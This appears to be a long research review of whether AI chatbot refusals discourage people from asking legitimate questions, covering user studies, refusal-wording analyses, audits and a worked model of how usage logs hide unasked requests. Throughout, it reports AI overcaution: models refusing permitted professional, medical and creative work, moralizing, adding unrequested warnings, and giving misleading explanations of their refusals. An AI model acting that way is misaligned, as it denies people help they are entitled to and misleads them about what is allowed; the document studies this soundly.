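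If rewording fails, an AI user can take the question to another chatbot. Social media users find it harder to leave, because their friends and followers would have to move with them. AI users should therefore be more likely to switch services and less likely to drop a subject, at least if they believe another service would treat them differently.

Other differences make chilling more likely with AI. Two in five of the Reddit users had not noticed that their own post was removed, but hardly anyone would miss a refusal, because it appears in place of the answer. Each refusal can then shape what the user expects next time. Hidden interventions, such as deliberately weakened answers, are more like Facebook's feed. Users who don't know about them will probably blame something else, as Facebook users blamed their friends, and may decide that they asked badly or that the model is not very good.

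The habit of building theories from limited evidence should carry over to AI, because it doesn't depend on having an audience. Facebook users built theories about posts they were only trying to read. People who have seen a chatbot refuse something its rules allow will probably also trust those rules less, as the users in Mayworm and colleagues' interviews did. But AI users may not keep quiet as often because of their theories, since they have more ways to test them and lose less when a test fails.

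People who use AI chatbots have fewer ways to test a theory about the rules against other people's experience. Most of the Facebook users who knew their feed was filtered had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others. A woman whose swimsuit photo Instagram had removed could see that similar photos in advertisements stayed up. A nurse using a chatbot can't see the questions other nurses have asked or the answers they received. That keeps her from picking up their mistaken theories, but it also leaves her own uncorrected.

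AI users compare experiences on forums, but they are more likely to post a refusal that annoyed them than an ordinary helpful answer, so readers may overestimate how often chatbots refuse. Few people will post about embarrassing subjects at all, so someone who has been refused an answer about a sexual problem may find no sign that the same chatbot answered the question for somebody else.

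## Do AI refusals change what people ask afterwards?

Studies of surveillance and social media can only suggest what AI users might do. Most research on AI users collects opinions and ratings, but a few users have described what they did after a refusal, and one of their accounts nearly fits the definition of a chilling effect.

### Complaints on Reddit

The account comes from the second half of the study by Gao and colleagues, whose first half analyzed companies' policies. In October 2024, the researchers searched seven Reddit communities about AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney, for posts containing words such as "censor", "filter" and "refuse". They kept the posts about moderation of creative work, such as fiction and pictures, and analyzed a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments.

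One commenter complained that OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, gave "too many warnings for nothing". They described thinking of something to try, "becoming afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not trying anything". Eventually they stopped using the tool.

Unlike the nurse, this user is real. They had ideas for pictures but never requested them because they feared a consequence they couldn't predict. It is less certain that the requests would have been legitimate, since nobody else saw the ideas. The user also didn't say in the comment whether they took the ideas to another image generator.

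The commenter was afraid of warnings, which are worse than not getting a picture. Another user believed that every blocked prompt "counts towards a hidden 'ban' counter", and a third had waited five months to recover an account that OpenAI closed because of DALL-E's moderation. Such fears make a refusal seem more serious, and they had some basis, since some of the tools' policies did tie account restrictions to what people tried to generate.

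Finding out where the limits lie can also use up a person's messages. A ChatGPT user complained about having to redo a message ten times to discover which words triggered the filter, which left few messages for the actual task. Rewording is easy with unlimited messages, but a person on a small allowance may decide that the idea isn't worth it.

These comments can't show how often people hold back. The researchers searched for posts about being blocked, and forums attract annoyed users and miss those with embarrassing questions. The researchers did not count how many users had stopped asking for things. They also looked only at creative work, and a fear of arbitrary warnings about pictures may not carry over to a factual question about a drug. To protect users' privacy, they changed some wording in the quoted comments.

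The researchers also found users who appreciated the moderation of three of the six tools discussed in these communities. One was glad that DALL-E would not make fake images that could be used as evidence of adultery.

### What users think sets off a refusal

The Reddit users had several folk theories about why moderation went wrong. One, who only wanted a portrait, concluded that DALL-E had banned the word "headshot" for its violent meaning. Another blamed chance, because a harmless prompt might happen to produce an image that the filter would catch. A third suspected the developers of bias after failing to get pictures of Elon Musk and Joe Rogan from a tool that accepted the names of other famous people.

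In 2024, a ChatGPT user suspected that the service treated accounts differently according to their history. The user said it often refused friends who "constantly try to break it", but let 95% of the user's own attempts through. The user was speculating, and the friends' requests may simply have been more objectionable, but OpenAI later introduced account-wide checks that work in a similar way.

People who suspect a list of banned words can try a synonym, and those who blame chance can resend the same prompt. But people who think the service keeps a tally have a reason not to experiment, since each failed attempt might make the next request harder to get through. Of the theories Reddit users described, this one seems the most likely to stop people from making legitimate requests, although the researchers did not test how these beliefs affected behavior.

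Some users asked the chatbot for the reason. One had requested pencil sketches of foxes, and the filter had blocked one of the four images. ChatGPT said it did not know why. Another user said that ChatGPT, when asked for a reason, will "just make up something based on the prompt". This is plausible when a separate classifier has blocked the request, because the language model may have no information about the decision. In another case, Gemini refused to write a video script involving hypnosis and finger snapping, saying that this could be dangerous and was a job for a professional. Explanations like these can mislead users about what the service allows.

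People may also have theories about chatbots before they encounter a refusal. For *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople about how chatbots work. Participants formed theories from their own experience, comparisons with familiar objects, and technical terms they had heard, such as "machine learning". The theories covered where chatbots get their knowledge, what they are like and what to expect of them. These theories also shaped how people used chatbots.

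What someone compares a chatbot to could affect how they interpret a refusal. If the nurse thinks of it as a kind of search engine, she may take a refusal as a sign that she phrased her question badly. If she thinks of it as a kind of pharmacist, she may conclude that she should not have asked. The focus groups discussed chatbots in general, so this is an inference from their findings.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

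People who confide in a chatbot may take a refusal personally. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The study defined refusals broadly, including responses that steered the user to another topic, yet only 13 of the 32 users had experienced one while seeking support.

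One woman, who had started having very personal conversations with ChatGPT after a parent died, recalled that her first refusal felt "awful" and that she was ashamed. She said that many users experienced refusals as "shaming and blaming us". A man was chatting about how alcohol made him more tired as he got older when the chatbot said it could not give medical advice, which he had not asked for. After that, he no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side, and he began to fear being watched and wonder what "they" would do with what he had told it.

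People reacted differently to refusals. One man was furious when ChatGPT would not discuss something, because he thought of it as a friend. He later decided it had been right to tell him to seek help, and came to see refusals as a sign that he was getting too worked up. He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center. Another participant accepted that the machine was "trying to be safe" but "still felt like nobody could help me".

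Several refusals led a woman who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance to switch to Gemini. She had been thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT told her it could not break curses for her, which she had not asked it to do. Gemini could not always go as deep as she wanted, but she felt it could at least guide her.

None of the users quoted in the study describes dropping a subject. The participant who felt that nobody could help comes closest, but the quoted remark doesn't cover what that person did next. The interviewers report asking about the conversations, the refusals, people's emotional reactions and what they wished had happened instead, but not about which subjects people had since avoided. They also recruited people who used chatbots for support, so anyone who had given up after an early refusal was less likely to take part.

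The clearest description of someone going silent comes from a therapist talking about her human clients. When she has to break confidentiality to keep a suicidal client safe, the client often resolves to stop confiding in her, thinking "I don't want you to call the police again." She tries to repair the relationship afterwards, and doubted that an AI could do the same. However, her clients were afraid that the police would come to their door, and a chatbot that only declines to discuss a subject gives its users far less to fear.

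In the survey, participants also rated the psychological impact of refusals in scenarios based on news reports and Reddit posts, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Together, the two groups expected a worse impact in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07). If they are right, much of the distress fades, which gives reason to doubt that most refusals have lasting effects. But they were predicting how a person would feel, and someone who recovers from a refusal may still decide not to raise the subject again.

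### Experiments on how people rate refusals

Early experiments compared ways of refusing requests. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people considered brief denials with no further information more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones. *Let Them Down Easy!* extended this comparison to 480 people, who made 3,840 ratings in total. Each participant read eight prepared requests instead of writing their own. For each request, they were asked to imagine having a given motive and then rated a prepared response.

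Participants also rated how willing they would be to use the chatbot again. As with the other ratings, flat refusals lowered this one the most, and partial answers lowered it less than half as much. This rating is closer to later behavior than a satisfaction rating is, but it measures willingness to return to the chatbot, not to the subject. The participants also had no real need for the answers. Someone pretending to collect jokes for a coffee-table book loses nothing if the chatbot refuses, so their stated intentions are a weak guide to what a person with a real question would do.

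Real users also get refusals mixed in with useful answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the frequency of refusals made a difference. Each of their 599 participants went through 18 questions on topics such as health, law and finance, and saw prepared responses appear as if a chatbot were typing them. Some responses were correct and others deliberately false. One group received no refusals, while the other groups received either two or four. Some refusals gave no reason, and others stated that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information it found was conflicting.

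People rated their satisfaction with bare refusals at about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they had seen two or four. Giving a reason raised the rating to 1.91 when refusals were rare but only to 1.41 when they were frequent, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. Participants preferred the false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

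Yet a few unwelcome refusals among many answers did not significantly lower people's overall opinion of the system. This score combined 13 ratings, including whether they intended to use it in future. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on average than the ones that did. The overall result counts against the idea that refusals generally drive people away.

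The result is less informative about whether refusals put people off particular subjects, because the refusals were about missing or conflicting information and did not suggest that a question was forbidden or improper. Someone who reads "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" after a question about finance has little reason to feel accused. The researchers had also left out polarizing subjects such as politics and religion.

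Participants also had to continue to the end, so the hot stove effect could not occur. In the model of the decision to ask, a fearful user stops once a refusal seems at least 30% likely. Suppose such users treat the 18 questions as a single subject and are free to stop. If two of the responses are refusals, placed at random, about 15% of these users would give up before the end. With four refusals, about 45% would. But in the experiment, even fearful participants had to see the answers that followed an early refusal. By the end, they would put the chance of another refusal at 13% after two refusals or 22% after four, which is low enough to keep asking. An experiment that let people leave or choose their own questions might therefore find a larger effect.

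### Real users choosing between two answers

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type their own requests, see responses from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to sort the refusals by reason. It labeled a refusal as ethical if the model cited safety, law or propriety, and as technical if the model lacked the ability or information to respond.

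| Type of response | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |

Normal answers won 36% of the time. People who want an answer predictably choose the model that gives one. The difference between the two types of refusal is more interesting, because neither gives users what they wanted. Pasch suggests that people may find ethical refusals paternalistic or feel judged by the model.

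Some of the gap could arise because ethical refusals are compared with better answers, rather than because users feel judged. Technical refusals often occur when a request is beyond what the models can do, such as reporting today's gold price, so the competing answer may well be wrong. When a model refuses on ethical grounds, the other model may have fulfilled the request.

Pasch also ran the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which left 70% of them unflagged. The unflagged prompts included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users preferred the refusal 7% of the time when the prompt was unflagged and 11% when it was flagged, so they were slightly more tolerant of refusals when the request was more obviously objectionable. The 70% figure suggests that models often gave people a moral reason for declining something fairly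 innocent, but it isn't an over-refusal rate, because an unflagged prompt may still break a company's rules.

### When the wording implies that the question was wrong

Giving a moral reason for a refusal could affect what people ask later if it persuades them that they should not have asked. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) examined the language chatbots use to refuse requests they treat as unsafe. The refusals tended to open with an apology and then moralize, advising users about what was "important" and "not appropriate".

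In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the reasons they gave for refusing. Seventy percent of the refusals appealed to ethics, for example by calling the request harmful or illegal, and 23% gave no reason. Only 6% cited the company's rules, and 1% said the model was unable to help. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

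Models varied widely in how they refused. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. If both models refused the same question, the person using Claude might therefore think it was wrong to ask, and the person using GPT-4o would have no idea what the problem was.

All 200 requests were harmful, so disapproval was often reasonable. It becomes a problem when a model mistakes a legitimate question for a harmful one. If the chatbot tells the nurse that discussing dangerous doses would be irresponsible, she may decide that a decent person would not ask about naloxone either. If it instead says that it has no reliable information on dosing, she has no reason to feel ashamed, but she may conclude that it knows little about drugs.

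People who ask about suicide and self-harm may already feel ashamed. The models were gentler than usual with these requests, but about 40% of their refusals still described what the user wanted to do as wrong. Expressions of concern can also imply an accusation. When asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts about harming others. A crime writer who got this response could reasonably conclude that the service had taken them for a potential attacker.

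*You Shouldn't Have Asked* suggests that the wording of a refusal might affect what people request in future, but it examined only the models' responses, not how users reacted. The ratings in *Let Them Down Easy!* offer a little support. How a chatbot responded predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the motive behind the request. They concluded that a model's behavior may shape people's beliefs about how it should behave.

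Penney's theory depends on a similar step, in which people take a refusal as evidence of what is acceptable. But the participants were judging questions the researchers had written. People may be quicker to defend their own questions, especially when they know they meant no harm.

Many of the users in the other studies objected to the refusals. The man who had mentioned alcohol said that being told to see a doctor was "infantilizing", and the woman who asked about prayer found the refusals she received "insulting". The Reddit users mostly blamed the filters. People who think a refusal is absurd may expect another one, but they are unlikely to feel that they did something wrong.

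### What each study measured

Hardly any of this research recorded what people asked after a refusal. Pasch excluded about 7,500 conversations that went beyond the first message, because follow-up messages would have made users' choices harder to interpret. That made sense for a study of preferences, but it removed the data on what people did next.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, came closer to answering the question, using data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They built a statistical model of how users choose between safe and risky prompts, and which AI model they prefer when some are likely to refuse. They mainly found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for users with risky prompts. This is consistent with displacement, since people who expect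 one model to refuse have a reason to value another. Testing for a chilling effect would require comparing the same person's requests before and after a refusal.

| Study | What it measured | What it shows about later requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reported behavior, in Reddit comments | One user gave up on ideas and then on the tool |
| Li, Kim and Lou | Beliefs about chatbots and reported strategies | Nothing about requests after a refusal |
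| Tang and colleagues | Reported feelings and behavior | One user switched services, and nobody is quoted as dropping a subject |
| Wester and colleagues | Frustration and perceived usefulness | Nothing |
| *Let Them Down Easy!* | Satisfaction and stated intention to use the chatbot again | Nothing, because the researchers wrote the requests |
| Nahar and colleagues | Satisfaction, with stated intention as part of an overall score | Nothing, because the questions were fixed |
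| Pasch | Preference between two responses | Nothing, because the analysis stopped at the first message |
| Kireyev and Vitorino | Choices of prompts and models, through a statistical model | How refusals may affect the mix of safe and risky prompts |
| Kireyev's study of conversation logs | Observed behavior | Whether another message followed in the same conversation |

None of these studies followed people after a refusal to see whether they returned to the subject.

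Satisfaction is a poor substitute for the missing data on what people ask after a refusal, because people can resent a refusal and keep asking, or accept it and stop. The woman who found ChatGPT's refusals insulting took her questions to Gemini. The man who came to see refusals as a sign that he was too worked up would probably have rated them higher, but he may be the one who now asks less.

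## Who has most reason to hold back, and what is lost or gained when they do?

Researchers know more about whom AI models refuse than about who stops asking afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers send a model many requests that differ in one detail, such as the country or the user's stated identity, and count the refusals.

An audit measures how often an AI refuses people's requests, but not how often people avoid asking. People may keep asking after many refusals or give up after one. But expectations come partly from experience, so the people who are refused most often have the most reason to expect another refusal.

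### Criticism of political leaders

For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers put seven requests to ten commercial models in March 2026: a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions and two texts about violence. Each request named a leader, an office, an institution or a government in one of ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no laws against such criticism or rarely enforce them. The researchers sent each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

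The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. They refused requests for opinions equally often for both groups (41%), and they refused nearly all requests about violence. The gap for flyers and limericks varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate rose from 16% to 59% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0% to 30%, but GPT-5.2's barely changed, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. Local law can't fully explain the gap. Taiwan lets people criticize its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of flyer and limerick requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places.

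The models' explanations could also mislead users about the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, with the explanation that it would decline for any political figure, "regardless of country". But it made the flyer against Donald Trump all five times, and did the same for King Charles. A user who believed the explanation would see no point in asking for a flyer against Trump.

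The Board's researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address and used cloud services with the optional filters switched off, so people using the companies' own apps may see different refusal rates. The researchers counted a limerick without any criticism as a refusal. Someone who asks only what the Thai king's critics say, and not for a flyer, might get a full answer.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested a more ordinary question by asking 14 models to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals, but these were unevenly spread. Two Russian models refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about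 others, and Gemini, with its default filters on, refused most about people from the United States and other developed countries. The models date from 2024, and some refusals meant only that the model did not recognize the name.

The language of a question can also change the answer without causing a refusal. In *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, Associated Press reporter Didi Tang (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, it said China is not generally considered one, while in Chinese it said this depends on the definition. Such an answer gives users no reason to avoid the subject, but they also can't tell from it that they might have learned more by asking in another language.

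### Identity and fiction

Some early audits suggested that models treat users differently depending on who they say they are. Poole-Dayan and colleagues added short biographies to test questions and found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 withheld information more often from users who seemed to speak weak English, have little education or live outside the United States.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) describe that work and test two newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked the models to complete fragments of Wikipedia sentences on race, gender, religion and politics. Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be a Black man than when the user claimed to be a white man. It was slightly less likely to refuse users who claimed to be Singaporean than those who claimed to be white. Qwen 3 never refused.

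Gemma's gap is real but may be weak evidence about how it handles sensitive questions. Of its 1,743 refusals, 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and the prompts were in fact incomplete sentences. Simply adding a biography also increased evasions. Gemma evaded 95 requests in standard English with no biography, but an average of 424 each from the white and Singaporean users.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated how much identity affects refusals. They told 16 open-weight models to answer as one of 15 kinds of person, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, and gave them simple classification tasks. The model and task affected refusals more than the identity did. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, an older Llama 2 model refused 87% of the time, while the newest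 Llama model refused 0.1%. But the second generation of Gemma refused more than the first. Because the identities described the role the model was playing, the results are only indirect evidence about users.

Models may also refuse because of the group a request mentions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a Llama 3 model that was given the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" and declined to say anything that people might find discriminatory. A user who got this reply might wonder what else about being Jewish the model would not discuss. Between groups, however, that model's refusal rates differed by at most 1.16% after the researchers adjusted for some groups appearing more often in toxic test prompts.

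Many bias audits would miss differences like these because they discard refusals before scoring the answers. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined the responses that one such step removed. All came from the same model, one of three, which in one dataset had refused North Korean prompts 2.15 times as often as American ones. When the researchers put the refusals back, none of seven standard scoring methods identified the disparity.

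The recent evidence on fiction is mostly complaints. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects reports that Google's Gemini app began blocking harmless stories and role-play after an update in August. One user said Gemini had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a "security risk". The site is anonymous and exists to document AI's faults, so its account shows that some writers were annoyed but not how often Gemini blocked them.

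### Professionals whose work resembles misuse

In the recent audits, identity usually changed refusal rates by a few percentage points. A person's job can matter much more, because some legitimate work uses the same words as an attack.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues analyzed 2,390 prompts from an American college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts served a permitted purpose, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to act on as refusals. The models refused most often when students asked for help hardening a system, which means closing off ways to attack it.

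Explaining the purpose seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of prompts that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention of authorization from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick. If current models still do, the nurse might make a refusal more likely by mentioning that she is a nurse.

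Biologists have a similar problem. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. One hazardous task was to produce an unnamed protein, which an attached file showed to be a toxin. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and software refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

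Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters, which seemed to react to wording. With GPT-5.5, for example, filters blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%. The researchers had chosen routine tasks full of words such as "pathogen", so the rates don't apply to biology questions in general. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of benign biology questions. It also found that a model could refuse dangerous requests more often without refusing harmless ones more often.

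For clinicians, the risk of refusal depends on the specialty and the model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Fable 5 from before Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August. The model refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, while Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none. A plainer prompt, without the instruction to act as a clinical support system, got answers in only 9.3% of the refused cases. It was also hard to predict which cases the model would refuse. It answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, and refused the third.

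In Anthropic's app, an older model would normally have answered in Fable 5's place, but these researchers connected to Fable 5 directly. Fable 5 refused far less often in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of 20 models on 610 mental health conversations. Fable 5 refused three of the conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused ten, and the other models refused none. Opus 5's refusals were mostly about psychiatric medication and requests that sounded as if they came from clinicians.

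| Legitimate work | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening a computer system | Three models from 2024 | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | The same three | 34.3% |
| Reading system logs | The same three | 0% |
| Routine biology research with risky-sounding terms | 16 combinations of model and software, 2026 | 7% to 74% |
| Medical licensing questions | Claude Fable 5, before August 2026 | 17.4% |
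| Diagnosing rare diseases | Claude Fable 5, before August 2026 | 99.4% |
| Mental health conversations | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 0.5% |

AI safety researchers also have reason to expect refusals, since they often test models by asking for things a model ought to decline. The best-documented cases involve evaluators, who measure what new models can do. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 at its launch. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that the model refused about 35% of the tasks. Vals AI, another evaluator, found that counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56% and its rank from second to 94th.

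The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, withheld all its questions from Fable 5 because of data retention rather than refusals. Anthropic required all users of the model to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private test.

At least one scientist has described avoiding Fable because of its filters. A genomic language model researcher, quoted in natolambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, wrote, "I won't even try to talk to Fable". This is close to a direct report of requests that were never made, although the researcher may have taken the questions elsewhere.

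In the model of the decision to ask, someone who knows the refusal rate is 99% should stop asking even if refusals don't bother them at all. At 43.8%, the rate for hardening a system, a fearful user would stop but someone untroubled by refusals would continue. Professionals may therefore have good reason to avoid an AI model.

### What people may lose

Unanswered health questions are the most worrying possibility, but models seldom seem to refuse ordinary medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended medical questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Each language had only 400 questions, so the Zulu figure represents eight refusals.

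Low refusal rates don't help people who wrongly expect more refusals, as the nurse does. No study has measured how often people go without health information because they expect a refusal. The loss might be greater for people who use chatbots for mental health support, since some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed felt ashamed or alone after a refusal. The idea that people also hold back legal questions because they expect a refusal is conjecture too.

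There is better evidence that refusals hinder research. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Wintermute and colleagues point out that when an AI agent works through many steps, a single refusal can make the whole task fail. Nobody has measured how much refusals slow science, and a researcher who switches to another model may lose only a few minutes.

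One researcher switched models and compared the results. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus had refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence) the same week it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September, a colleague asked several models how the chemical saponin helps remove human cells from clinical samples, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused. The colleague, an expert in the method, scored the older Claude Opus 5 at 75% and two open-weight Chinese models at 85%. DeepSeek's model took under four minutes and cost five cents.

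This was a single question with one grader, but it shows that displacement doesn't always lead to a worse answer. Displacement may also weaken the safeguard, because no company checks what people ask when they run an open-weight model on their own computers. If scientists can get the refused information that way, so can people with bad intentions.

People who turn elsewhere can be harmed when the alternative is less careful. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested models with risky requests for dietary advice, including some from users who disclosed an eating disorder. None of the models refused consistently. Some first recommended a specialist, then gave dietary advice that was often unsafe. A person whose usual chatbot refuses might turn to one of these models instead, though the study did not follow anyone from one service to another.

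It is harder to show that opaque moderation narrows political inquiry. The Oversight Board's results show that an activist in Brisbane may have more trouble getting an AI to write a flyer about Saudi Arabia than one about Chile, but an activist who cares enough to hold a protest can also write a flyer without help. It is reasonable to fear that people will then read or ask less about Saudi Arabia, but no evidence yet shows that they do.

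### The case for caution

Some people should hold back, and a safeguard that discourages them is working. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked this work though no law required it to. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some of these researchers tried to hide the purpose of their work, and that a single request can look legitimate even when it contributes to a dangerous project.

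The strongest argument for broad filters is that a filter that blocks only obviously dangerous requests will miss a dangerous project that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic had this kind of risk in mind when it launched Fable 5 and, according to Silicon Canals, said it was necessary to be "overly conservative". If a mistake could contribute to an epidemic, blocking many homework questions may be reasonable.

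Many users also lost little. AIChief describes a June test by The Verge in which Fable 5 refused questions about what causes hay fever and how asthma medicine works. The older model that took over usually answered accurately. A student who only wanted to understand hay fever lost almost nothing, and would have lost little more by using an encyclopedia.

The argument for broad filters is weaker if they miss dangerous requests. In tests by Wintermute and colleagues, the systems that refused the most routine work also tended to refuse the most hidden hazards, but even the strictest refused only 62% of those hazards. Broad refusals gave some protection but seriously hindered ordinary research. The researchers found early signs that models could spot more hazards when they could examine the attached data, which a filter that reacts to words does not do.

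### Why a count of missing requests would not settle the matter

Even if researchers could count every legitimate request that a safeguard discouraged, they would still need to know how much each person lost, after allowing for what that person did instead. They would also need to know how much harm the safeguard prevented, because the count would leave out harmful requests that people decided not to make.

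Whether a filter is worthwhile also depends on how much each lost request matters and how much risk the filter removes. If a biology filter discourages a million legitimate requests, and each user loses the equivalent of $2, the total loss is $2 million. Preventing a $100 billion disaster would justify that loss if the filter lowered the disaster's probability by at least 1 in 50,000. If most users have good alternatives and the average loss is only 20 cents, a reduction of 1 in 500,000 is enough. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate such small changes in probability with any confidence, so two people could agree on the number of missing requests and still disagree about the filter.

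An average loss also doesn't show who bears it. A million people who each lose a little are in a different position from a few hundred specialists in rare diseases who can't use the best available model for their main work. Wintermute and colleagues argue that no benchmark can determine the right amount of refusal, because that depends on values and on who is using the system. They would apply different standards to a public chatbot and a platform that serves only verified scientists.

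A safeguard should also be compared with the best alternative, not only with no safeguard. The broad biology filter on Fable 5 could have been justified in June, when Anthropic had nothing more precise ready, and no longer justified in August, when a narrower filter was available. Users might have held back the same number of requests in both months.

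## Why do usage records hide the requests people stopped making?

A company that records every request can calculate its chatbot's refusal rate only for the requests people send. The nurse's question about naloxone never reached the service, so it counts as neither refused nor answered. Each user who stops asking about a subject the chatbot often refuses makes the company's refusal rate look slightly better.

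### How the refusal rate can fall while more requests go unmet

Suppose people have 10,000 legitimate requests for a chatbot in a month. The chatbot refuses 30% of requests on a sensitive topic, which accounts for 1,000 of them, and 1% of the other 9,000. If people send them all, it refuses 390, and the measured refusal rate is 3.9%.

Now suppose half of the people with a question on the sensitive topic expect a refusal and never ask. The chatbot receives 9,500 requests and refuses 240 of them (150 plus 90), or about 2.5%. The system hasn't changed, but the number of unmet requests (those it refused or never received) has risen from 390 to 740.

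| Share who give up on the sensitive topic | Requests sent | Refused | Measured refusal rate | Never sent | Unmet in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 390 | 3.9% | 0 | 390 |
| Half | 9,500 | 240 | 2.5% | 500 | 740 |
| Nine in ten | 9,100 | 120 | 1.3% | 900 | 1,020 |
| All | 9,000 | 90 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 1,090 |

The measured rate looks best when everyone has abandoned the topic. But the 740 unmet requests overstate the harm, because the chatbot would have refused 150 of the 500 missing requests anyway. Users therefore lose 350 answers by giving up, and some will find those answers elsewhere.

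If a server fault had deleted half of the log at random, the measured rate would still be about 3.9%. The missing requests in the example cause a problem because they were unusually likely to be refused. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after they account for everything they have recorded. An income survey has this problem if high earners are less willing to state their income than lower earners with similar jobs and education.

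An analyst could correct the refusal rate in the simple example, because whether users gave up depended only on the topic. The chatbot still refuses 30% of the sensitive requests it receives, so an analyst who knew that these used to make up a tenth of all requests could restore the old proportions and recover the original 3.9%.

The correction fails if the people most likely to be refused leave first. Suppose half of the sensitive requests are about dangerous doses, which the chatbot refuses 50% of the time, and half are about first aid, which it refuses 10% of the time. If everyone stops asking about doses, the refusal rate for the whole topic drops from 30% to 10%. Restoring the topics' old proportions then gives an overall refusal rate of 1.9%, about half the true figure. The analyst could separate doses from first aid, but each group may contain further differences that nobody has thought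 to record.

Users who keep trying inflate the refusal rate, since someone who sends a refused question five times may add five refusals to the log. The nurse's unasked question adds none, so the rate gives the most weight to the people who are hardest to discourage.

### Discouraged borrowers and empty shelves

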